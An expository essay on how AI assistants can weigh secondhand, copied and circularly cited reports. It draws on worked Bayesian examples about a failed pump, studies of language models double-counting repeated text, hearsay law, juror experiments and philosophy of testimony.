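| One | 0.74 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Five | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

Each relay moves both numbers a fifth of the way towards one half. After enough relays they are nearly equal, and the probability is back near its starting value of 0.2.

The calculation assumes that the engineer said either that the pump failed or that it didn't, and that everyone in the chain passed on one of those two messages. It also assumes that each person knew only what the previous person said, made mistakes independently of the others, and was equally likely to err in either direction. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a dramatic story is more fun to repeat than a dull one.

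If the poster turns one in ten denials into a reported failure but never does the reverse, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.19, or 4.3, and the probability is 0.52, almost the same as before. If the poster turns one in ten reported failures into a denial but never does the reverse, the ratio is 0.72/0.09, which is still 8. Nearly all the drop in probability in the table therefore comes from relays who turn denials into reports of failure. A poster who does this to three in ten denials would bring the probability down to 0.37, lower than two relays who make balanced mistakes would.

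The direction of the exaggeration matters for denials too. If a poster who is known to exaggerate failures writes that the engineer said the pump was fine, the assistant can give this as much weight as a denial directly from the engineer, as long as the poster never understates failures. An assistant that can't estimate how often someone misreports claims can still consider which version of the story that person would have preferred to tell.

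To apply these rules, a model has to count the links in a chain of reports. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models a chain in which a witness tells one person, who tells another, for up to six steps, and asked how each person came to know the fact. Four models made no mistakes, but five labelled some relayed reports as first-hand testimony. Adding a list of who had told whom helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o was right at every step when it read the chain as ordinary sentences, but with the list it was right only a quarter of the time by the sixth step.

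### Three witnesses or three copies

Corroboration is support from evidence that doesn't derive from the same source. Suppose the probability that a pump failed is 0.2, or odds of one to four. Three people then report that it failed, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, which raises the odds to sixteen to one and the probability to 0.94. If the second and third people copied the first, their reports add nothing, so the combined ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 0.50.

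Reports are independent if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in another more likely. They can still be related. Three honest witnesses, for example, will tend to agree because they all saw the same pump.

If the twenty articles were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds of a failure would be about 275 billion to one, which is so extreme that the assumption of independence is suspect. Suppose the assistant finds that all twenty reprint one news agency's story. They then count as one report, and the probability of a failure is 0.50. If one newspaper also sent its own reporter, who found a worker with first-hand knowledge, a second likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 0.80. If the agency's reporter got the claim from the forum post, the articles add no evidence beyond the post.

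The assistant often won't know whether reports are copies. Suppose that a failure has a prior probability of 0.2, and that each reporter working alone would report one with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Three reports then say there was a failure. If the chance that all three would come from a single source was even before their contents were known, the probability of a failure is now 0.61. If that chance was only one in ten, the probability is 0.83.

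With twenty articles, a one in ten chance of copying leaves the probability at just 0.53. It is this low because twenty independent reporters who are each right 80% of the time would all report a real failure only about once in 87 cases. If these are all the outlets that covered the fire, their perfect agreement is therefore a strong sign that they copied, even though the articles were probably independent before anyone read them. More agreement can thus be weaker evidence than it looks, unless the claim is so easy to check that every reporter would get it right.

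Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose three posters each spoke to the same engineer, and each reverses what they heard 10% of the time. One post gives a probability of 0.51, and three that agree give 0.66. The extra posts make it less likely that the engineer was misheard, but they can't correct the error if the engineer misread the gauge. However many posts agree, the probability can't exceed 0.67, which the assistant would have reached by hearing the engineer directly.

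Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models can handle partial dependence between reports. The models read six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. When that correlation is 0, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at 1.

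When the prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer in nearly every case. The researchers then told them to count each source once, using only its earliest report. Both followed the instruction, and where the reports were independent, their answers got worse, typically by about 20 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to count dependent reports too heavily, so the same instruction improved its answers when the reports fully depended on each other and worsened them when they didn't. Counting each source once therefore works well for copied reports, but it discards useful evidence when separate observations share a source label.

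### Do models count copies?

A web search doesn't supply correlations, and models often do much worse when they have to judge repetition for themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented entities. For example, a model might have to choose between two tables that gave different birth dates for the same person. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented governments, newspapers, social media users or private individuals.

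The models ranked governments above newspapers, and both above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 ranked newspapers higher when they had larger circulations, and social media users higher when they had more followers.

The researchers then set a social media user against a government and showed the user's table twice. The repetition added no new source or information, but it moved the models' preference towards the user by 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now favoured the user. Showing identical tables from two different users moved the preference by about 34 points. Putting both users' names above a single table moved it by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

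The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to an additional person, which is close to the opposite of what they should do. A second user might have independent knowledge, though the prompt gave no evidence of it, while a second copy of the same user's table can't add any information.

Telling models that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. They trained it on newspapers and individuals and tested it on governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. That reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.55, came in a comparison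 between a government and an unattributed table, where the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

These models answered without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were identical. A program could have deleted the duplicates, as the researchers acknowledge. Copied news articles are harder to filter out because they carry different headlines and come from different outlets.

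Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a case closer to the twenty articles. They showed models either one or three reports of a claim about an invented person and asked whether the claim was true. The three reports had identical text but came from different invented outlets. In one version, they added a note that all three were reprints of a single agency story. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

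| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no other information about those people. A model that used the note correctly should have accepted the copies about as often as a single report, but none did. The two smaller models largely ignored the note, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that something was wrong with the story, although a reprinted story is no less reliable than the original.

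Splitting a text into pieces can also change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points. Many retrieval systems cut long pages into passages before a model reads them, so a long page may gain weight just from being split.

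### Following the links back

A model can discount copied reports only if it can identify them. In a version of Jiao and colleagues' test, every page used the same neutral language, and only the citations showed whether the pages shared one origin or rested on two. A model should state the claim as established less often when there is one origin. GPT-5.5 stated it as established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 with two, o3 in 12 and 71, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none and 50. The other nine models hardly distinguished between one origin and two. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, treated the claim as established in 68 cases with one origin and 75 with two.

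Haiku had done very well in the main test, where the original forum poster admitted to guessing. It was apparently reacting to the admission, not to the links. This matters because people who guess on the web don't usually say so.

A model may recognise that two reports share an origin and still give the second too much weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, showed models two publications from the same medical trial. When asked directly which new report was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three sets of studies. When asked to weigh the evidence, it gave the second publication from the same trial too much credit in all five attempts per set. In later sets, telling it to group reports by study reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The number of attempts is small, but the experiments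 with news outlets and bad advice showed the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it.

To count origins, an assistant should trace each page's support for the claim back to where it starts. A prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this starting point the "evidence root" and lists signs that pages share one, including nearly identical passages, the same unusual numbers or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP". Liu and colleagues point out that two articles may take one measurement from the same place and still have independent evidence about something else. For instance, two newspapers might both copy the agency's claim about the pump, while each interviews its own witness about when the smoke appeared.

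Copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. This probably underestimates near-copying, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so many copies' partners were missing. Of 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were agency copy, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

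A text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second method looked for names, dates and numbers that were not in the earlier article, since independent reporters usually add some. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised just 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details. Someone can also make a rewrite look independent by inventing details.

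Sometimes the text doesn't show whether one report was copied from another. If two reporters write "The pump stopped at 2.10 pm," one may have copied the other, or both may have read the same gauge. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when different histories could have produced identical text, no method can always recover the origins from the text alone.

Journalists sometimes require two independent sources before they publish a claim. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that applies this rule automatically to false claims, each with one original report and ten copies. The system recognised each copy with probability 0.92 and treated any copy it missed as a second source. It accepted 57% of the false claims, which matches the chance of missing at least one of ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Someone who wants to defeat the rule can raise that chance by publishing more copies.

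Models judged claims better when shown one report from each detected group of copies instead of every report. The share of copied falsehoods that four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most about 4 points. The method didn't help against two sources who agree on a lie in advance and write it up separately.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) notes that mistaking a repeated report for a new observation can lead to counting evidence twice, while the reverse mistake can lead to discarding evidence. If the assistant dismissed the maintenance log as another version of the rumour, it would lose the best evidence in the case.

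### Circular citation and machine-written text

A claim can also appear to confirm itself. Suppose a news site repeats the forum post, and the poster then adds, "Now confirmed by the press." A later reader finds the post and the article citing each other, but neither citation leads to anyone who saw the pump. The article may have added evidence if its reporter checked the claim, but the poster's update adds none.

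Language models make such loops easier to create and harder to detect, because they can rewrite a claim many times without leaving matching text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and estimated that about 16% of the sources these assistants cited were AI-generated. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those sources were false or formed loops. A machine-written summary of a safety report can be accurate, but it is still a retelling, so an assistant should look for the report itself instead of counting both as independent evidence.

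Search can increase the share of machine-written text that a model sees. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, created a collection in which 67% of the pages were AI-generated and written to rank well in search. These pages made up more than 80% of the results. The accuracy of the answers stayed about the same, so someone who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice that the answers had come to depend on a less varied set of sources. If those sources shared an error, fewer other pages would be there to contradict it.

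Machine-written pages can contain the same mistake even if none copied another. If several publishers ask the same model why the plant burned, they may publish the same wrong answer under different names. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes this point about teams of AI agents. Three agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a search tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

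### What a memory summary leaves out

An assistant that works for days or weeks can't reread everything, so it keeps summaries. Each summary is another retelling, which the assistant may later treat as a source. Suppose it writes one note each on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, all drawn from the same agency story. On Thursday it finds three notes that agree. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this "false corroboration" and proposes that a system trace every note back to its original sources and count two notes as independent only if each has at least one acceptable original source and they have none in common.

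Notes can also contain claims that their sources don't support. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compared the stored memories of AI agents with the interactions they were meant to record. Many memories that seemed unsupported by their own citations did have support elsewhere in the history, but 17 to 21% still had none after a wider search. Some combined true facts into a stronger statement that nobody had established. For example, an assistant might read that the pump was old and that an alarm sounded, and store "the old pump set off the alarm".

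Even an accurate summary can leave out how much evidence supports a belief. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees one head in two tosses should expect heads half the time, and so should someone who sees twenty in forty. If each then sees another head, the first should raise that estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. A note recording only the 50% estimate would be enough for either of them to predict the next toss, but not to work out how far to revise the estimate afterward.

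Li and colleagues found that models often gave the same tosses different weight when they were presented as a list than as a summary. They also took lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth it moved much less, and in the sixth it moved about as far. Because the error can go either way, developers can't fix it by applying a standard discount to summaries.

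Writing out the counts before answering largely fixed the problem, but the models also have to use the counts. The three smallest models often gave a summary of 64 tosses little more weight than a summary of eight. When models did reason from written counts, they followed them even when they had miscounted. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

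So "the pump probably failed, 67%" is a poor note for the assistant to leave itself. A better one would record that an anonymous poster quoted an engineer, that twenty articles reprint one agency story, and that the assistant hasn't found where the agency got it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the text of a statement separately from who said it and whether it may count as fact. The system did better than existing memory systems on two tests of long conversations.

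The accuracy of these labels depends on the model that writes them. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to label the origins of claims, and it marked 41 poorly sourced claims as independently supported. The four models that read its labels presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers. Keeping a link to the original pages lets a later reader check the label. A model can do this only in its notes, because the sources of what it learned in training may already be lost.

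### What a signature can prove

Before a court considers whether a document is true, the party offering it has to authenticate it. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) explains that under Rule 901 the party must show enough to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. For the maintenance log, that means evidence that it is the plant's log. Authentication doesn't remove the hearsay problem, because a genuine log can contain a false entry.

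Computers can do some of this work with signed provenance records. Under a common standard, a photograph, video or other file carries a record of where it came from, what edits people have made, and who signed for each step. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to the file, so changing the file without updating the record breaks the match. A program verifies the record by checking the fingerprint and then confirming that the signer's certificate comes from a trusted authority.

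A missing record proves little, since a screenshot or an upload to a social media site can remove it from a genuine file. A valid record can also mislead if someone has stolen the signing key or an insider has misused it. Even a properly used signature supports only certain claims. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) lists what different records can establish about messages between AI agents. The sender's signature supports the claim that the sender wrote the message, but doesn't show that anyone received it.

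Suppose the assistant finds the maintenance log only as a photograph on the forum. A genuine entry would have a likelihood ratio of 90 and raise the probability of a failure to 0.96. If there is a 5% chance that the person who posted the photograph would have forged such an entry whether or not there was a failure, the ratio falls to about 15 and the probability to 0.79. A valid signature from the plant's own logging system, if it ruled out forgery, would bring the probability back to 0.96. The signature couldn't raise the probability further, because the technician could still have named the wrong pump.

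The company's press office could sign its statement too. The signature would remove what little doubt there was that the company had denied the failure, but the denial's likelihood ratio would still be 0.92.

Signed records may be more useful for counting origins. If twenty articles carry the same photograph of the pump, and its record names one photographer, the assistant has one photograph to assess. But separate signatures don't show that the signers learned of the failure separately, since two reporters can each sign an honest article based on the same rumour.

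## Whether to exclude a doubtful claim or only discount it

Suppose the assistant has traced the forum post as far as it can and still doesn't know who the engineer was. It can give the post little weight, or it can reason as if it had never read the post. American courts take the second approach by default, excluding hearsay unless an exception applies. If a good reasoner should never exclude evidence this way, a model should ignore the ban on hearsay, but it can still learn from the law's reasons for doubting it.

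### The case against excluding anything

In 1827 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* that courts should hear almost all relevant evidence and allow for its defects. He thought a wrong decision based on incomplete information did more harm than one based on imperfect information. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action can't expect to do worse by first looking at evidence that takes no resources to obtain.

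Suppose the user owns a similar plant and has to decide whether to have its pump inspected for $10,000. If the pump at the burned plant failed before the fire, the user's pump has the same fault, and ignoring it will cost $30,000. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability of a failure is above one third. At the assistant's starting probability of 0.2, the user should skip the inspection, because the expected cost of skipping it is $6,000.

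Suppose the user now hears from the engineer, who says "it failed" with probability 0.8 if the pump failed first and 0.1 if it did not. The engineer reports a failure 24% of the time, and the user then pays for an inspection. In another 4% of cases, the pump failed first but the engineer doesn't say so, and the user loses $30,000. The expected cost falls to $3,600. If the user instead hears the engineer's answer through a poster who reverses it 10% of the time, the expected cost is $4,480. The secondhand report is less useful than the original but still much better than no report.

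After five such relays, a report of a failure raises the probability only to 0.29. The user should skip the inspection whether or not the report mentions a failure, so the expected cost is $6,000 again. The report is useless but harmless, unless the user mistakes it for the engineer's own words and orders an inspection whenever it mentions a failure, which raises the expected cost to about $6,560.

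Exclusion would have saved this user $560, but it helps only when someone overvalues a report so much that they would decide better without it. A user who treated the poster's report as the engineer's own words would also overvalue it, but would still make the right decision every time. Ignoring the report would lose that user $1,520 on average.

Many courts in continental Europe follow something like Bentham's policy and leave judges free to evaluate the evidence. But German criminal courts, for example, must normally examine a person who perceived a disputed fact, and can't just read out a record of an earlier interview. Bentham, similarly, would have excluded hearsay if the court could question the declarant without disproportionate delay, trouble or expense. Both rules give even a court that could discount hearsay perfectly a reason to refuse it when better evidence is available.

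### Do jurors overvalue hearsay?

Good's proof assumes that people give evidence the right weight, but the traditional defence of the hearsay rule is that jurors don't. Psychologists began to test this claim about jurors seriously around 1990.

Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992), in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, describe an early experiment in which Landsman and Rakos (1991) had mock jurors read trial transcripts that varied the strength of both the hearsay and the other evidence. The jurors said that strong hearsay mattered more to them than weak hearsay, but they convicted no more often with strong hearsay than with none.

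In the other experiment, Miene, Park, Borgida and Anderson showed jurors a videotaped trial. Some saw only circumstantial evidence, while others also saw an eyewitness, a hearsay witness who gave virtually the same facts, or both. Jurors convicted less often after the hearsay than after the eyewitness testimony, and adding the hearsay to the circumstantial evidence didn't significantly raise the conviction rate. The researchers thought jurors might even be undervaluing hearsay. Three of them returned to the subject in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (1992).

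A verdict is a crude measure of how much weight a juror gives a report, because a juror can take the report seriously and still not be certain enough to convict. Kovera and colleagues therefore asked 162 students to rate the witnesses as well. The students judged a lawyer accused of inventing a defence for a client. The witnesses were graduate students who described two meetings between the lawyer and the client, both scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*. Three eyewitnesses had watched the scenes and described them after one day, two days or a week. Six hearsay witnesses had watched only a recording of one eyewitness's account, and repeated it a day or a week later.

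The delays greatly reduced accuracy. The eyewitnesses correctly recalled 30, 20 and 11 details, while the hearsay witnesses averaged 13 after a day and fewer than 5 after a week. In one comparison, the mock jurors rated eyewitnesses' accuracy at 5.36 and hearsay witnesses' at 4.19. They also rated hearsay witnesses as more accurate after the short delay (4.69) than after the long one (3.54). But they didn't rate the eyewitness who recalled 30 details as significantly more accurate than the one who recalled 11.

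Kovera and colleagues conclude that jurors are sceptical of hearsay and can tell good hearsay from bad. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because the jurors were watching the person who repeated the story and could hear how much that person remembered. The main danger of hearsay is that the original speaker may have been wrong, and the jurors showed little sign of detecting this. They gave the highest rating for the quality of hearsay testimony, 5.13, to a witness who was repeating the least accurate eyewitness. That rating may just reflect a good performance, since there was only one hearsay witness for each combination of eyewitness and delay, but it gives no reason to think that jurors can assess someone they never see.

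Jurors give an account less weight the more times it has been retold. Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, gave 156 people a summary of a trial for theft from a shop and asked them to rate the eyewitness evidence on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.09 when the eyewitness testified, 3.23 when the manager repeated the eyewitness's account, 2.88 when the owner repeated the manager's version, and 2.15 when the owner's business partner repeated the owner's.

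These results are evidence against the claim that jurors treat hearsay like any other testimony, but they don't show that jurors discount it enough, because nobody knows what the right ratings would have been. The comparison with eyewitnesses is also a poor guide if jurors trust eyewitnesses too much, as the similar ratings for good and bad eyewitnesses suggest. *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data* is less encouraging about jurors in general, since it found that people have trouble telling good evidence from bad and give similar weight even to flimsy kinds.

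The traditional defence of exclusion may apply better to some language models than to jurors. Experimenters can tell a model how reliable a source is and then compare its answer with the correct one. Some models did badly on this test, moving towards the claims of a source described as never right, and others used sources they had been told to distrust. But the strongest models combined partly dependent reports almost perfectly when they had all the probabilities. Developers should therefore measure whether a model overvalues a certain kind of evidence before they decide to exclude that evidence.

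### Making people bring something better

Nance (1988) argues in *The Best Evidence Principle* that exclusionary rules of this kind make most sense as a way to get lawyers to present the best evidence they can reasonably obtain. This defense of exclusion doesn't depend on jurors being bad at weighing evidence. Good's proof takes the evidence as given, but in a trial the lawyers choose what to present. A prosecutor with a nervous eyewitness might prefer to call the calm police officer who took the eyewitness's statement, but a ban on hearsay removes that option.

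Jurors may themselves discourage lawyers from keeping a witness out of court and offering hearsay instead. In another of Sevier's experiments, with 118 people, a customer saw a theft, called the emergency number and identified the thief. Participants gave his identification an average strength rating of 5.51 when he testified himself. The rating was 4.69 when the operator who took the call repeated it because he had died, and 3.83 when the operator repeated it because the prosecutor wanted to keep him from being cross-examined. These differences were only marginally significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Sevier (2012), in *Omission Suspicion*, had already found that jurors consider why a lawyer is offering hearsay. But they can penalise a lawyer for hiding a witness only if they know about it.

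An assistant that searches for its own evidence isn't withholding evidence from itself, so it doesn't need a ban on secondhand claims to keep it honest. It does need a reason to keep searching, because if it finds the forum post first, it may answer from the post and never look for the maintenance log. Nance's principle suggests that it shouldn't rely on the post while better evidence is easy to find. Once that is no longer the case, it can stop searching and use the post if it has found nothing better.

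The incentive argument applies more directly to the people who write what models read. If AI assistants thought a failure much less likely whenever a company denied it, the company would have little reason to publish its temperature readings, which might show something awkward. If assistants ignored bare denials, the company would have to publish the readings for its denial to have any effect. One assistant's policy probably won't change what a company does, but a policy shared by the assistants of hundreds of millions of users might.

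### The right to face a witness

A third defence of exclusion doesn't depend on accuracy. The U.S. Constitution gives a person accused of a crime the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use an absent witness's statement if it fell within a firmly rooted hearsay exception or had particular guarantees of trustworthiness. The Court replaced that test in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004).

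Michael Crawford had stabbed a man and said it was self-defence. His wife Sylvia had seen the fight, and her recorded statement to the police cast doubt on his story. She didn't testify because of a state rule that protects married couples. The trial judge let the jury hear the recording because it seemed trustworthy. An appeal court applied a nine-factor test and disagreed, but the state's highest court sided with the trial judge. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected reliability as the test for "testimonial" statements, which formal statements to the police usually are. Prosecutors can use such a statement to prove what it says only if the witness is unavailable and the accused has had a chance to cross-examine them. There may be narrow exceptions, including one for defendants who kept the witness away on purpose.

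The Court also complained that judges could use the old test to justify almost anything. One court had found a statement more reliable because it was detailed, and another because the accusation was fleeting. One had found a statement more reliable because the speaker was in custody, and another because the speaker wasn't. A model assessing a source's credibility can likewise reach its conclusion first and then describe an anonymous post as either "specific and detailed" or "suspiciously detailed" to fit. This is harder to do if the model writes down how each feature would count before it reads the post.

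Members of the public seem to understand the right to confront an accuser as a matter of fairness. Sevier ran one experiment, with 122 participants, based on Raleigh's trial. In the group told that the accuser testified, 52.5% were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2% in the group told that the prosecution used only the accuser's written confession. Of the dissatisfied people in the second group, 65.5% said their main concern was fairness.

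In a pilot study, people also thought a trial was less fair when a witness repeated a relative's accusation against the defendant. They didn't object to a report of which mast the defendant's phone had contacted. Sevier suggests limiting the hearsay rule to accusations. But the phone report was also a routine technical record, and the accuser was a possible suspect, so reliability may explain part of the difference.

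The right of confrontation doesn't affect how likely it is that the pump failed. An assistant can wrong the operator by writing that he ignored an alarm when its only source is an anonymous post he can't answer, but not by privately giving that claim a probability of 0.5. A model therefore has a reason to be stricter about which accusations it repeats than about which evidence it considers. If the user only wants to know whether to inspect a pump, the assistant can usually leave out the operator's name.

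Of the three defences, this one applies mostly to trials, as does the court's need for verdicts that the public will accept. The worry about overvaluing evidence applies to a language model if tests show that the model overvalues it. The argument for better evidence applies to models as a rule about searching for it.

### Three lists of factors

Some modern rules combine the two policies. Some let a judge admit hearsay that fits no traditional exception, and others let a judge weigh all hearsay, but both kinds specify what the judge should consider.

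The American version is Rule 807, the residual exception. Until 2019, a statement needed guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the other exceptions. The committee note in *Federal Rules of Evidence Amendments for 2019-2020* (2019) explains that this standard was hard to apply because those exceptions differ so much and some aren't based on reliability. Judges now decide directly whether the statement is trustworthy enough, considering the circumstances in which the declarant made it and any corroboration. The statement must also be better evidence on the point than anything else the party can reasonably obtain, which is close to Nance's principle.

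The forum post would almost certainly fail. The party would have to give its opponent the declarant's name, and nobody knows who the engineer is. Little about the post suggests that it is trustworthy, and the maintenance log is better evidence of the same fact. If the log had burned, the post might be the best evidence left, but it would still fail the other two requirements.

In English criminal cases, section 114 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* allows a judge to admit hearsay when this is in the interests of justice. The judge must consider nine factors, including how much the statement would prove if it were true, what other evidence is available, and how difficult it would be for the other side to challenge it. One factor is the reliability of the person who made the statement, and another is the reliability of the evidence that they made it. For the forum post, the first is the engineer's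 reliability and the second is the poster's. Under the American rule, judges leave the second to the jury, who can watch the witness who repeats the statement, but the assistant has to assess both.

The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers that English courts have other safeguards, including the power to exclude hearsay or stop a case in which the hearsay is unconvincing.

English civil courts admit hearsay and use the list of factors in section 4 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995 to decide how much weight to give it. *Law sheets no 4 hearsay evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020) recommends the same list to coroners. A coroner's job is more like the assistant's than a trial judge's is, because a coroner investigates a death without two sides arguing the case. The table applies the list to the forum post.

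| What the court may consider | The forum post |
|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the person who made the statement? | The assistant can't find the engineer, but the user could send the poster a message |
| Did the person speak at the time of the events? | The post has a date, but the engineer's remark doesn't |
| Is it multiple hearsay? | Yes, the poster is repeating the engineer |
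| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | Nobody knows, because both people are anonymous |
| Is it an edited account, or did the person make it with someone else or for a particular purpose? | The poster gives one sentence and leaves out the rest of the conversation |
| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation? | Anonymity has that effect, but it may be there to protect the engineer's job |

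The list doesn't show how far the assistant should move its belief, and several rows partly describe the same problem, the speakers' anonymity. Subtracting something for each row would count that problem more than once. It is better to estimate how each answer changes the probability of the post if the pump failed and if it didn't. The extra retelling lowers the likelihood ratio from 8 to 4.1. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the poster made up the engineer and would have written the post whether or not the pump failed. The ratio then falls to 2.9, and the post raises the probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.42.

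This is enough to justify the inspection in the earlier example, so if the post were the only evidence, excluding it would mean skipping a justified inspection. If the assistant also has the maintenance log, the post raises the probability only from 0.96 to a little under 0.99. Courts likewise lose little by excluding weak hearsay when they have much better evidence, but they can lose a lot when they don't.

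### Does an unknown speaker deserve belief?

Under the hearsay rule, a party who wants to use a statement must show why a court should hear it. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary listeners should be just as demanding.

David Hume thought that our trust in what people tell us rests on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Thomas Reid replied that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in young children, but they trust the most. In his view, people naturally and properly trust others first and learn to be more careful later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern debate to these two positions.

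Elizabeth Fricker sides with Hume. She argues that listeners need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, since otherwise they would be entitled to believe a random blogger just because they know nothing against the blogger. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are closer to Reid and think we may believe what we are told unless we have a reason not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main objections. Most of us have checked very few of our beliefs about history or medicine ourselves, and if we check one person's word against another's, we are still relying on testimony. Young children couldn't learn anything from their parents if they first needed evidence that parents are reliable. Someone who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger.

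Hume's standard is especially hard for a model trained on text to meet, because nearly everything it could use to check a claim is another claim. Coady argues that we couldn't learn what people's words mean if their reports were mostly false. If he is right, a model that has learned to use a language has some reason to think that testimony is often true, but that is little help in judging the forum post. Burge argues that a message we can understand appears to come from a rational source, and that rational sources tend to be right. This is a weaker reason for trust now that software can produce any number of fluent pages about a pump nobody has looked at.

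Likelihood ratios remove part of the disagreement. Suppose a stranger gives correct answers 70% of the time. If the hotel could be on any of ten corners and the stranger's mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine, naming a corner has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ (0.3/9) = 21. That raises the probability of that corner from 0.1 to 0.7. If an equally reliable stranger says that the pump failed, the ratio is only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.37. A listener who trusts both speakers equally can therefore reasonably believe the directions and doubt the report about the pump.

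But someone still has to choose the 70% figure, and philosophers disagree about whether a listener may assume such a figure without evidence. A ban on hearsay in effect starts with a likelihood ratio of one and requires evidence for anything higher, while a rule of default belief starts well above one. People lie about blame more often than about street corners, so a model can start with a different rough figure for each kind of statement and adjust it as it learns about the speaker.

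Fricker also allows that young children may trust their parents without the reasons she requires of adults. A model in training is in a similar position, since it can't assess sources before it has learned what a source is. Its developers have to assess them on its behalf, and can either remove doubtful text or label it.

### Removing text from training

Removal can work well when developers want a model not to know about a subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model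 from what it later retrieves.

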